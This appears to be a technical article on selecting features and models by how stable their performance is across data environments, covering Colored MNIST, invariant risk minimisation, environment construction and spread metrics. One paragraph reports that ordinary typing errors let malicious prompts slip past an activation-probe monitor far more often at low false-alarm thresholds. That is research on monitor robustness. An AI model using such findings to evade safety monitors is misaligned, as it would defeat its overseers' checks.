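# Choosing Learned Features and Models by Their Stability Across Environments

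## Why average accuracy can favour features that fail elsewhere

Developers usually rank models by average accuracy over all their data. A feature can raise this average because of a relation that does not hold elsewhere. A model that relies on the feature can then predict well on the developers' data and badly on data from another hospital, camera or year. To address this common failure, developers can use a family of machine learning methods that select features and models by their stability across environments. The idea comes from causal statistics. Developers measure accuracy separately in several data sources and prefer a candidate whose accuracy changes little from one source to the next. The candidate may be an input variable, a feature inside a neural network or a whole trained model.

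### Features, environments and risk

In supervised learning, a model receives inputs with known labels, such as scans with diagnoses, and learns to predict the label of a new input. A feature is a property of the input that the model can use to make that prediction. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) defines a feature as a function of the input. For a picture of a coloured digit, one such function returns 0 for red and 1 for green, and another returns 0 for digits below five and 1 for the rest. In a table of patient records, the features are often the columns. A neural network builds its features during training, as patterns of activity in the layers between input and output. These are called learned features, and they may be ones that nobody named or intended.

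An environment is a data source or condition with its own distribution of inputs and labels, such as a hospital, a camera site or a text genre. Many papers call this a "domain". Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on, so it usually occurs when a model is used in a new environment.

The risk of a model f in environment e is its expected loss there:

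Rₑ(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with the input X and label Y drawn from environment e.

The loss ℓ measures how wrong a single prediction is. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is one minus the accuracy. Ordinary training pools the examples from all environments and minimises the average loss over the pool. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or average-loss training. Minimising the average is the right goal when future data come from the same mixture as the pool.

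Pooling does lose information, though. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. The shuffling also removed the record of which regularities hold from one writer to the next.

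### Colour against shape

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST, a variant of MNIST that much of the later literature reuses, to study the problem in a controlled form. Each image first gets a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for 5 to 9. This label is then flipped with probability 25% to give the final label, so a classifier that recognises every digit correctly still matches the final label only 75% of the time. Each digit is then coloured red or green, depending on the final label. Colour agrees with the final label in 80% of images in the first training environment, 90% in the second, and only 10% in the test environment.

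Two simple rules now compete. One looks only at colour, and the other looks only at shape and reads every digit correctly.

| Rule | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Training average | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Shape only (ideal) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Averaged over the training environments, colour is ten percentage points more accurate than shape. More data from the same two environments would not change that gap, and held-out examples from the pool would show the same gap because they follow the same distribution. Letting a model use both features does not help either. When colour and shape point to different classes, colour is right about 65% of the time in the pooled training data, so the most accurate rule on the pool always follows colour.

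Results from real networks roughly match this arithmetic. With average-loss training, the network of Arjovsky and colleagues scored 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment, where guessing would score 50%. Using colour alone would score 85% and 10%; the network's extra points in training presumably come from memorised examples. A network that saw only grey images scored 73.0% in the test environment, so the training data contained enough information for a decent result.

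Besides its accuracy, a feature like colour can have an early advantage simply because it is easy to learn. In Li and colleagues' experiments on a two-class Colored MNIST, the network learned colour quickly at the start of training, and digit category became dominant only later.

Colored MNIST is artificial, and its designers built it so that accuracy would collapse at test time. A less contrived example comes from pathology, where laboratories stain tissue differently and the differences show in the images. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) examined ten publicly available models that turn microscope images into learned features, using images of five cancer types from five medical centres. A simple classifier trained on the features of one model, Phikon-v2, identified the medical centre 99.3% of the time and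 the cancer type 83% of the time.

A feature can encode the centre without affecting predictions, so de Jong and colleagues also looked at the errors. They classified each image by the images most similar to it. When this gave the wrong cancer type with Phikon-v2, the closest misleading images came from the same centre as the classified image in more than 95% of cases, against 20% by chance. They doubt that the models will classify cancer type as accurately at new centres. This doubt seems well founded, but their experiment could not settle it because it tested the models only within these five centres.

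### Two kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels splits into two factors, P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X), and either can change. Covariate shift is a change in P(X), the mix of inputs, and concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), the chance of each label given the input.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but labels are assigned as before, as when a new batch of digits contains far more ones and twos than the old batch. The correct rule stays the same, but a model may have learned it badly for digits that were rare in training, and its average accuracy can also change because the new mix is harder or easier. Concept shift does more damage, since a rule that was correct, and that the model learned perfectly, becomes wrong. In Colored MNIST, for example, the colour that indicated class 1 with 80% or 90% reliability in training indicates class 0 with 90% reliability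 in the test environment.

The mix of inputs and the relation between a feature and the label often change together. In Colored MNIST, the mix of inputs changes along with the relation between colour and label, because colour matches the digit's own class in 65% of images in one training environment, 70% in the other, and 30% in the test environment. The relation between shape and label stays the same throughout.

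A stable feature has the same relation to the label in every environment considered. Researchers also call such features "invariant" or, in causal settings, "causal". An unstable feature is one whose relation to the label changes between environments, and researchers often call it "spurious" or a "shortcut". Stability depends on which environments are considered, so a feature may be stable across three hospitals and fail in a fourth.

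### Preferring what varies little

The colour rule scores 0.80 in one training environment and 0.90 in the other, while the ideal shape rule scores 0.75 in both. This difference in stability is visible without the test environment, which motivates the proposal to prefer candidates whose performance varies little, usually by subtracting a penalty for the spread from the average. With a heavy enough penalty, the shape rule ranks above the colour rule despite its lower average.

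*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al., 2020) explicitly states the assumption this proposal needs, which is that variation across the training environments is representative of future variation, although later shifts may be larger. Colored MNIST satisfies this assumption by construction. The link between colour and label changes by ten percentage points between the training environments, and by seventy or eighty between those environments and the test environment. Because the same link changes in both cases, the small change during training is enough to show that colour is unreliable.

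If colour agreed with the label 85% of the time in both training environments, the method could not detect that the colour rule is unstable. The rule would score 0.85 in each environment, with a higher average than shape and no spread, so the method would choose it however heavily spread was penalised. Splitting one pool at random creates this situation because, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out, two random subsets follow the same distribution and so are not diverse environments.

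There is a second gap, between a stable relation and stable performance. An example from Arjovsky and colleagues brings it out. A variable X₁ causes Y, and Y in turn causes X₂:

- X₁ is random with variance σ².
- Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ².
- X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1.

The environments differ in σ², which is 10 in one and 20 in the other. The best linear prediction of Y from X₁ has slope 1 in both, so X₁ is the stable feature. The slope from X₂ varies slightly, from about 0.95 to 0.98. But predicting from X₁ gives an expected squared error of 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second, while predicting from X₂ gives an error just under 1 in both. Ranking the features by the average and spread of their errors would therefore favour X₂, which would predict badly in any environment where something other than Y sets the value of X₂. Similar errors across environments are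 evidence of a stable relation but not proof, particularly when some environments are noisier than others.

### From causal prediction to a variance penalty

Economists in the 1940s used the term "autonomy" for the idea that if one mechanism in a system changes, the others keep working as before. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015; journal version 2016) turned a version of this idea into a statistical procedure. The distribution of a target, given all its direct causes, stays the same when an experimenter interferes with any variable other than the target, so the procedure looks for causes by testing for this stability. For each set of input variables, it tests whether the target's relation to that set is the same in every environment. It discards the sets that fail and keeps the variables common to all the sets that pass. The procedure bounds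 the probability of naming a false cause, and researchers don't need to know exactly what changed between the environments.

The procedure suits data with a modest number of meaningful variables, because the number of possible sets doubles with every variable added and a single pixel is not a plausible cause. In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed invariant risk minimisation, which applies the requirement to learned features instead of input variables. The network should find a representation of the input for which the same classifier is the best possible in every training environment. In 2020, Krueger and colleagues replaced this requirement with a penalty on the variance of the risks across the training environments, which is simpler to compute. Their method requires only that the model do about equally well in every environment, so the example with X₁ and X₂ is a bigger problem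 for it than for invariant risk minimisation.

*Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) keeps the assumption that some features relate to the outcome in the same way in every environment, but does not appeal to causality. The method in *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) judges a subset of features by fitting a separate simple predictor in each environment and taking the mean and variance of the held-out losses.

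### Other things called stability

Earlier work in statistics used "stability" in a different sense. In *Stability Selection* (2008), Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed running a variable-selection method on many random subsamples of one dataset and keeping the variables it selects often. *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications* (2024) defines this kind of stability as consistency across training sets from the same distribution. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) still uses the word this way, counting how often each feature is selected over repeated resamples. Such a count protects against features that look useful by luck in one sample, but not against colour in Colored MNIST, which would very likely be selected in every resample of the pooled training data.

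A third meaning concerns random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that fix a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained models that differed only in such arbitrary choices. The models scored alike on ordinary held-out data but differently on stress tests, which probe behaviour under changed conditions. The paper calls this underspecification, meaning that the training data do not determine which of many equally accurate models training produces. It separates this problem from failures in which the training data reward an unreliable feature, where one would expect every run to show the same defect.

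On Colored MNIST, average-loss training gave a mean test accuracy of 17.1% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. The network performed poorly in a very consistent way, so stability across seeds does not show that a model will work in a new environment. The same caution applies to learned features that reappear when researchers repeat an analysis. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports results for a small sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. Across five seeds, 93.3% of its features had a close match in another run. This is good evidence that the features are not accidents of one run, but it does not show whether their relation to any label would hold in a different environment.

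Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019) combined two checks in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* to look for genes related to a known cholesterol gene in mice on two diets. They used the diets as environments to separate stable relations from unstable ones, and repeated subsampling to see how reliably each gene appeared in the stable or unstable group.

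## Choosing the environments and measuring the spread

To rank candidates by stability, developers need a set of environments and a measure of how much each candidate's score varies between them. A penalty applied later cannot correct mistakes in either. If every environment shares a shortcut, the shortcut will look stable. Most of the measured spread may be noise when each environment has few examples.

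### What has to differ between environments

An unstable feature can be detected only if its relation to the label changes between environments, as colour's did in Colored MNIST, and larger changes are easier for a training method to exploit. *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Choe, Ham and Park, 2020) extended the Colored MNIST experiment and reported that the practical version of invariant risk minimisation works better when the unreliable correlation varies more between training environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reported the same tendency in text classification.

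The requirement applies to each shortcut separately. Suppose two hospitals stain tissue differently but both mark suspicious areas in ink. Comparing them can expose a model that relies on the stain, but not one that relies on the ink. Adding one hospital that uses no ink would help more than adding ten that do. The guarantee that Arjovsky and colleagues proved for linear models likewise assumes that the number of environments grows with the number of inputs and that the environments differ in enough independent ways. Few projects come close to meeting these assumptions.

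The useful relations also have to stay the same across environments. If two hospitals use different criteria for the same diagnosis, a real sign of disease will relate differently to the label in each and will rank lower for stability. Checking first that labels mean the same thing in every environment helps avoid this.

### Natural divisions

Most projects start from divisions already in their records, such as hospital, camera site, year or text genre. The right choice depends on where or when the model will be used. If it will be used in new hospitals, each hospital should be an environment. If it will be used next year, each past year should be an environment, with the latest year held out for testing.

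Natural divisions show realistic differences, including ones that nobody anticipated. But two hospitals differ in many ways at once, including their equipment, their patients, the proportion who are ill and how staff assign labels. A difference in accuracy therefore does not reveal its cause, and a particular shortcut may not differ between the hospitals at all. Results with such divisions have been modest. Grunenwald and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that invariant risk minimisation had no consistent advantage over average-loss training on WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts.

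Often the records don't divide the data into useful environments. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) presents an algorithm that infers a division from the data, searching for the one most informative for invariant learning. Such an algorithm cannot expose a shortcut that agrees with the label in every training example, because the relation stays the same however those examples are grouped.

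### Divisions built around a suspected shortcut

Developers who already suspect a shortcut can build environments in which its strength differs. Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, did this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Known shortcuts in datasets for this task include negation words in the hypothesis, which tend to go with contradiction, and high word overlap between the two sentences, which tends to go with entailment.

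With an artificial shortcut, such as an inserted token, the experimenter simply sets how often the token agrees with the label. A natural shortcut needs more work, since nobody can detach it from the sentences. Dranker and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Train a "biased model" that sees only the shortcut, for example only the hypothesis.
2. Call an example unbiased if this model's prediction is close to uniform over the labels. Otherwise call it aligned if the model gets the label right and misaligned if it gets it wrong, leaving out close calls.
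3. Draw m aligned, n misaligned and k unbiased examples for each environment. The strength of the shortcut there is m/(m + n), and its prevalence, the share of examples that contain it, is (m + n)/(m + n + k).

For instance, an environment of 1,000 examples with strength 0.7 and prevalence 0.8 would hold 560 aligned, 240 misaligned and 200 unbiased examples. Dranker and colleagues used two training environments with strengths of 0.7 and 0.9. Constructing them discarded data, leaving about 305,000 of some 549,000 training pairs for the hypothesis shortcut. It also did not fully isolate strength, since prevalence was 0.68 in one environment and 0.96 in the other.

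They then compared average-loss training with invariant risk minimisation. The figures are percentages, showing accuracy for the first two shortcuts and macro F1 for word overlap. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class.

| Shortcut | Test examples | Average-loss training | Invariant risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted token | Token right 80% of the time | 93.5 | 92.3 |
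| Inserted token | Token always wrong | 79.2 | 83.5 |
| Hypothesis wording | Aligned | 97.4 | 91.4 |
| Hypothesis wording | Unbiased | 84.5 | 82.6 |
| Hypothesis wording | Misaligned | 62.6 | 65.1 |
| Word overlap | Aligned | 96.7 | 95.4 |
| Word overlap | Unbiased | 85.2 | 83.8 |
| Word overlap | Misaligned | 62.7 | 64.1 |

As hoped, the invariant method did better where the shortcut gave the wrong answer and worse elsewhere, but the gains on natural shortcuts were small. The 1.5-point gain for word overlap is well within the variation between training runs, whose standard deviation was 3.9 points for the invariant method. Gains also depended on having plenty of data and a common shortcut. With small training sets, average-loss training did better on both natural shortcuts.

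The benefit also did not carry over to two independent benchmarks that target these kinds of shortcut. The invariant method did no better than average-loss training on one and worse on the other. Dranker and colleagues suggest that the shortcuts in those benchmarks differ from the ones their environments exposed. If so, constructed environments protect mainly against the shortcut their designer had in mind.

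The 2021 paper contains no experiment with text genres as environments, although Grunenwald and colleagues say Dranker and colleagues found limited benefits from genres and better results from environments built around a known bias. All the paper's training environments differ in the strength of a known shortcut, and its small gains come from those. Genres could plausibly do worse, because negation may relate to contradiction in much the same way in fiction and in government reports.

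Environments can also be constructed from labels already in the data. Grunenwald and colleagues took biographies labeled with profession and gender, and resampled them into two environments. Gender matched the typical gender of the profession 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. This method requires data that records the suspected shortcut, here gender, and includes enough people whose gender is atypical for their profession.

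### Divisions proposed by a language model

A language model can propose divisions of the data that nobody has recorded. Jang, Yun and colleagues (2026) tried this in *MOTIF* on a dataset of 753 two-dimensional halide perovskites, crystals in which organic molecules called spacers separate inorganic layers. They predicted the bandgap, the energy an electron needs to move freely through the material, for compounds whose spacer family was absent from the training data.

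GPT-4o received the name of each of 313 spacers and sorted it along nine axes, such as size, flexibility and polarity, with three or four groups per axis. The whole job cost $0.37, and the language model never had to estimate a bandgap. Each axis gives one candidate division into environments, which then passes through several checks:

1. Drop the axis if its largest group holds more than 85% of the training samples.
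2. For each of 30 input variables, fit one straight line to the bandgap over all samples, then a separate line within each group. Drop the variable if the separate lines fit significantly better.
3. Train a predictor on the remaining variables and score it by leave-one-environment-out validation. Keep the axis only if the error is lower than that of a baseline that uses no grouping.
4. Take the median prediction over the axes that survive.

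The comparison of lines is a Chow test, a standard test for whether a relation differs between groups. With G groups, N samples and m parameters per fitted line, its statistic is

F = [(SSE_pooled − SSE_separate) / ((G − 1)m)] / [SSE_separate / (N − Gm)],

where SSE is the sum of squared errors. A large F means that the relation changes between groups. A small F is weaker evidence, since small groups may hide a real change. That is one reason for the limit on group size. In a pilot, Jang and colleagues used five axes, one of which put every compound in the same group and another 99% of them. Only one axis was usable, and the error fell by just 1.2%.

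With the nine axes, the mean absolute error over six held-out spacer families fell from 0.122 to 0.111 electronvolts (eV). It fell for four families and rose for two. Random groupings gave 0.120 eV, so it matters what the groups contain. The variables that failed the test most often describe the spacer itself, such as its chain length and its family. A family indicator is an especially poor input because, for a held-out family, it is always 0 in training and 1 at test time. A variable that defines the environments should generally not also be an input to the model.

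Jang and colleagues also compared sources of environments, using a more cautious rule that blends the baseline with the best surviving axis.

| Source of the division | Mean absolute error (eV) |
|---|---|
| No division (baseline) | 0.1233 |
| Language model's axes | 0.1174 |
| Chemists' spacer families | 0.1190 |
| Automatic clustering | 0.1222 |
| Hand-written chemical rules | 0.1244 |

The language model's groups performed best, but only by 0.0016 eV over the chemists' families. Forward selection, a simpler method that adds input variables one at a time while the score improves, did as well without a language model. It reached 0.1169 with leave-one-environment-out validation and 0.1227 with ordinary validation. So most of the available gain seems to come from validating on whole environments, and the language model is an easy way to get environments when no good ones exist.

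Under the study's rule as described, a lower significance threshold should keep more variables, but the reported number falls from about 22 to 18 when the threshold drops from 0.01 to 0.001. This makes the reported best threshold hard to interpret.

### Keeping some environments untouched

Once developers have used a set of environments to rank candidates, the winner's results there no longer give a fair estimate of how it will do elsewhere, because it won partly by chance. If 20 candidates all have a true accuracy of 0.80, each is measured on 200 examples in each of four environments, and their errors are independent, the best average among them will be about 0.826. The smallest spread will be too small as well. Sampling error alone gives each candidate an SD of about 0.028 across environments, but the smallest measured SD among the 20 will usually be below 0.01.

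In the perovskite study, choosing the best axis for each held-out family after seeing the test errors gives an error of 0.100 eV, compared with 0.111 eV for the rule that doesn't use them. Using the test errors this way doubles the apparent gain over the baseline.

Environments used to make design decisions also can't serve as independent tests, so Jang and colleagues chose settings such as the significance threshold on two spacer families and kept the other four for testing. On those four, the error fell from 0.119 to 0.114 eV, or 4.3%, about half the 8.5% reduction in the main result. The two percentages come from different ways of combining predictions, so reuse of the test families may not explain all of the difference, but 4.3% is the safer estimate for a new family. Their figures of 0.1233 and 0.1174 match averages over all six families, including the two used to choose the settings.

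Developers with few environments can set one aside, run the entire procedure on the others, including the ranking, and test the winner on the one set aside, then repeat this for each environment. This estimates how well the procedure works, although each round may choose a different winner. Every choice inside the procedure still rests on few environments. When Jang and colleagues used inner validation on five to seven environments to choose the significance threshold separately for each family, the error rose back to 0.1215, almost the same as the baseline.

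### Choosing the metric

The spread depends on which metric developers use. Accuracy is the share of correct predictions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ordering.

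An invented example shows how these can disagree. In hospital A, where half the patients are ill, a classifier detects 90% of ill patients and clears 70% of healthy ones. It has the same rates in hospital B, where only 10% of patients are ill. In hospital C, half the patients are ill, but a different scanner raises every score by the same amount, so the classifier flags more patients as ill. The figures assume that scores follow a normal distribution with equal variance in both classes.

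| Hospital | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| B: fewer ill patients | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| C: all scores raised | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.90 |

Accuracy changes in hospital B only because the mix of patients is different. AUROC does not reflect the change in hospital C, which would matter a great deal to anyone using the classifier with a fixed threshold.

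Real monitors show a similar gap between metrics. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) studied a probe, a small classifier trained here to detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activity. Adding about three ordinary typing errors to each message lowered AUROC only from 0.998 to 0.9925. But at a threshold that allows 1% false alarms, the share of malicious prompts detected fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. The probe would look almost perfectly stable under typing errors if ranked by AUROC, but an operator who needs that low false-alarm rate would miss nearly six times as many malicious prompts.

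The choice of environments mattered more than the typing errors in that study. When David and colleagues held out whole datasets, AUROC fell to between 0.81 and 0.92 across five kinds of probe, before they added any typing errors. The results varied mainly with which dataset they held out.

Developers should compute AUROC within each environment. If the environments are hospitals, a pooled AUROC also compares ill patients in one hospital with healthy patients in another, so a model can score higher by recognising which hospital has more illness. Computing AUROC within each hospital requires both ill and healthy patients in every hospital.

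Loss depends on the predicted probabilities, so it can differ between environments even when accuracy is the same. The usual choice is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true label. It is 0.69 for an even guess between two labels and 6.9 when the model gives the true label a probability of 0.001, so a few confident errors can dominate an environment's score. The sensible default is to use the metric that matters in practice, with log loss as a more sensitive check.

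### Separating real spread from noise

Let aₑ be a candidate's score in environment e, k the number of environments and ā the average score. There are two common versions of the standard deviation:

- Population SD = √[Σ(aₑ − ā)² / k]
- Sample SD = √[Σ(aₑ − ā)² / (k − 1)]

The population SD measures the spread across the environments tested, while the sample SD estimates the spread in a wider population from which they were randomly drawn. Hospitals that happened to share data are rarely a truly random sample. For the colour rule, with scores of 0.80 and 0.90, the population SD is 0.05 and the sample SD is 0.071. When every candidate is scored in the same environments, both versions rank the spreads in the same order. But the same penalty weight produces a larger penalty with the sample SD, so a report should specify which version was used.

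Either version includes sampling error. If the true accuracy is p, the accuracy measured on n independent examples has variance p(1 − p)/n. With an accuracy of 0.80 and 200 examples, the variance is 0.16/200 = 0.0008, an SD of about 0.028. A candidate with the same true accuracy in every environment would typically show a spread of about that size.

The correction is simple, because independent sources of variance add. On average, the square of the sample SD equals the real variance between environments plus the average sampling variance. Subtracting the second part gives an estimate of the first:

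real variance ≈ (sample SD)² − average of aₑ(1 − aₑ)/nₑ.

Suppose a candidate scores 0.86, 0.81, 0.78 and 0.75 in four environments. The average is 0.80, the squared deviations add up to 0.0066, and dividing by 3 gives an observed variance of 0.0022, or an SD of 0.047. The number of examples behind these scores determines how much of that variance reflects real differences between environments rather than sampling noise.

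| Examples per environment | Average sampling variance | Estimated real variance | Estimated real SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0032 | −0.0010 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.0008 | 0.0014 | 0.038 |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0021 | 0.046 |

With 50 examples the estimate is negative, and it is usually set to zero. A negative estimate means the observed differences are no larger than chance would produce, but the candidate may still be unstable. The correction matters most when environments differ in size or candidates differ in average accuracy, because noise then inflates some spreads more than others.

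The formula p(1 − p)/n assumes independent examples. If 200 images come from 20 patients, ten from each, and correctness on two images of the same patient has a correlation of 0.3, the sampling variance is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large, and the SD rises from 0.028 to 0.054. For AUROC and other metrics without a simple formula, developers can use the bootstrap. They draw patients at random with replacement within each environment, recompute the score, repeat this many times and take the variance of the scores. The detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate is especially noisy because, with 200 negative examples, the threshold depends on only about two of them.

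A score from a single training run depends partly on the random seed, and adding test examples does not remove that source of error. Sampling error also affects training methods that compare environments. Kamath et al. (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found invariant risk minimisation "extremely fragile to sampling".

### How much a few environments can show

A spread based on four environments is a rough estimate, even with unlimited examples in each. If the scores are normally distributed across environments, (k − 1) times the ratio of sample variance to true variance follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of environments. This gives a 95% interval for the true SD as a multiple of the sample SD.

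| Environments | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 32 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 1.3 |

For the candidate with an SD of 0.047 over four environments, the interval runs from 0.027 to 0.17, covering sampling error and real variation together. If two candidates' scores were independent, one SD would have to be about 3.9 times the other for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. Testing candidates on the same examples helps the comparison because they share some of their noise, but a small difference in spread over four environments should still be treated as weak evidence.

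Splitting the data more finely gives more environments but fewer examples in each. Suppose developers have 800 labelled examples, accuracy is near 0.80, and true accuracy varies across environments with an SD of 0.04, which is a variance of 0.0016. The standard error of the estimated variance is about 0.0020 with four environments of 200 examples and about 0.0017 with eight of 100. Splitting further doesn't lower it appreciably, so the standard error is larger than the variance itself however they divide the data. A finer split also helps only if the new groups really differ.

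### When some environments are harder

Some environments are harder for every candidate because the images are blurred, the cases are subtle or the labels contain more mistakes. Raw spread then largely measures these differences in difficulty. *DGSAM* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tabulates the average accuracy and the SD across test environments for about twenty training methods on five image benchmarks. In these results, the benchmark affects the spread more than the method does. The SDs are between 11.5 and 13.1 percentage points on VLCS, which combines four photo collections, and between 5.2 and 9.2 on PACS, which covers photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

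Song and colleagues reasonably argue for reporting the SD next to the average, since a high average can come from environments that resemble the training data. But a low SD can also come from lower accuracy in environments where the task is easy. On DomainNet, a larger benchmark of picture styles, average-loss training had an average accuracy of 42.3% and an SD of 19.1 points, while invariant risk minimisation had 33.9% and 15.2 points. Both figures for the invariant method are about 80% of the other method's, which is what would happen if its accuracy were a fifth lower in every environment.

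Built environments have the same problem, because sorting examples by whether a crude model gets them right also sorts them by how clear they are. In Dranker and colleagues' experiments, models did far worse on misaligned examples than on aligned ones, but the shortcut explains only part of the gap. All five human annotators agreed on 60% of the aligned examples and only 38% of the misaligned ones.

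A partial remedy is to measure each score against the best attainable in that environment. Suppose the best attainable accuracy is 0.95 in an easy environment and 0.75 in a hard one. Candidate A scores 0.93 and 0.73, and candidate B scores 0.78 and 0.72. B has the smaller raw spread, although it is worse in both environments. A falls short of the best by 0.02 in each environment, while B falls short by 0.17 and 0.03, so A is steadier by this measure.

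Nobody knows the best attainable score in an environment, so developers have to estimate it, for instance from a model trained only on that environment, from the top candidate or from agreement between human experts. A model trained within one environment can use that environment's shortcuts. In Colored MNIST, the best attainable accuracy with both colour and shape is 0.80 in one training environment and 0.90 in the other, and the colour rule achieves both scores. The colour rule therefore has a shortfall of zero in both and looks perfectly stable, while the shape rule has shortfalls of 0.05 and 0.15. The adjustment reverses the correct ranking because the shortcut makes one environment easier. A reference model trained only on grey images would avoid this, but building one requires knowing that colour is the problem.

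Developers need no such knowledge if they compare each candidate with a refitted version of itself. They fit a predictor on the pooled data, refit it in each environment using the same features, and record how much refitting reduces the loss. If the relation is stable, refitting gains nothing, however hard prediction is in that environment. In the earlier example where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, the best slope for predicting Y from X₁ is the same in both environments, so refitting gains nothing even though the errors differ. For X₂, the gains are about 0.005 and 0.003. This measure correctly ranks X₁ as more stable than X₂, although detecting gains that small against an error of about 1 would take a great many examples.

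The benefit of refitting also depends on the metric. Refitting the colour rule doesn't improve accuracy, because following the colour is already the best use of colour in both training environments. It does lower log loss, by about 0.009 and 0.011, because the pooled predictor sets colour's reliability at 85% when the true figures are 80% and 90%. Refitting the shape rule improves neither metric. These comparisons require enough labelled data in each environment to refit without overfitting.

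Unequal difficulty also affects methods that impose stability during training, including those that penalise the variance of the loss. Kamath et al. show that invariant risk minimisation can learn a suboptimal predictor even when it captures the right invariances, because the loss differs between environments.

Using the same examples in every environment avoids much of the problem. Grunenwald and colleagues trained a classifier on film reviews in which the name Morgan Freeman usually accompanied praise and Adam Sandler usually accompanied criticism. They then tested it on each review unchanged, with the name that fits the review's verdict, and with the name that does not. With average-loss training, accuracy was 75.9%, 87.0% and 57.4% respectively. Only the names differ between versions, so the 30-point gap between the last two figures can't come from harder reviews. The same approach works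 for typing errors, image brightness or anything else an experimenter can change without changing the correct label. It does not work for differences between hospitals that nobody knows how to reproduce.

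## Combining the average and the spread in one score

The candidate with the highest average often doesn't have the smallest spread, so developers need a rule for trading one against the other. This section uses one invented example, in which developers want to detect a disease with one of three features, A, B or C, and have measured the AUROC of each in four hospitals. SD means the population standard deviation.

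| Feature | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Hospital 4 | Mean | SD | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.139 | 0.01925 |
| B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.022 | 0.00050 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |

Feature A is excellent in three hospitals and poor in the fourth, while feature B is decent in all four. Feature C is barely better than guessing, but its results hardly vary from one hospital to the next. Most people would choose B for a new hospital, and a good rule should do the same without much fine-tuning.

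### Five rules

As before, aₑ is a candidate's score in environment e and ā its mean over k environments, and s now stands for its SD. Five rules are in use or follow naturally from work on the problem:

- Mean minus λ times SD: ā − λs.
- Mean minus λ times variance: ā − λs².
- Worst environment: the smallest aₑ.
- Mixture of mean and minimum: (1 − w)ā + w × (smallest aₑ), with w between 0 and 1.
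- Floor, then spread: drop every candidate whose mean is below a chosen floor, and rank the rest by SD, smallest first.

These formulas suit scores where higher is better. With a loss, developers add the penalty instead of subtracting it, and the worst environment is the one with the largest loss. The next table applies each rule to the three features.

| Rule | Setting | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
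| Mean alone | none | 0.860 | 0.810 | 0.550 | A |
| Mean minus λ × SD | λ = 1 | 0.721 | 0.788 | 0.543 | B |
| Mean minus λ × variance | λ = 1 | 0.841 | 0.810 | 0.550 | A |
| Mean minus λ × variance | λ = 10 | 0.668 | 0.805 | 0.550 | B |
| Worst environment | none | 0.620 | 0.780 | 0.540 | B |
| Mixture | w = 0.5 | 0.740 | 0.795 | 0.545 | B |
| Floor, then spread | floor 0.80 | SD 0.139 | SD 0.022 | below floor | B |

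Under the SD penalty, two candidates tie when λ equals the difference between their means divided by the difference between their SDs. B overtakes A at λ = 0.05/0.116, or about 0.43, and C overtakes B at λ = 0.26/0.0153, or about 17. B ranks first for any λ between those values. The same calculation with variances gives ties at about 2.7 and 578.

The worst-environment rule has no setting to choose, but it uses only the lowest score. A feature scoring 0.95 in three hospitals and 0.77 in the fourth would lose to B by 0.01, although it is far better in the other three. The rule is also sensitive to noise. If one hospital contributes only 30 patients, its score will often be the lowest by chance.

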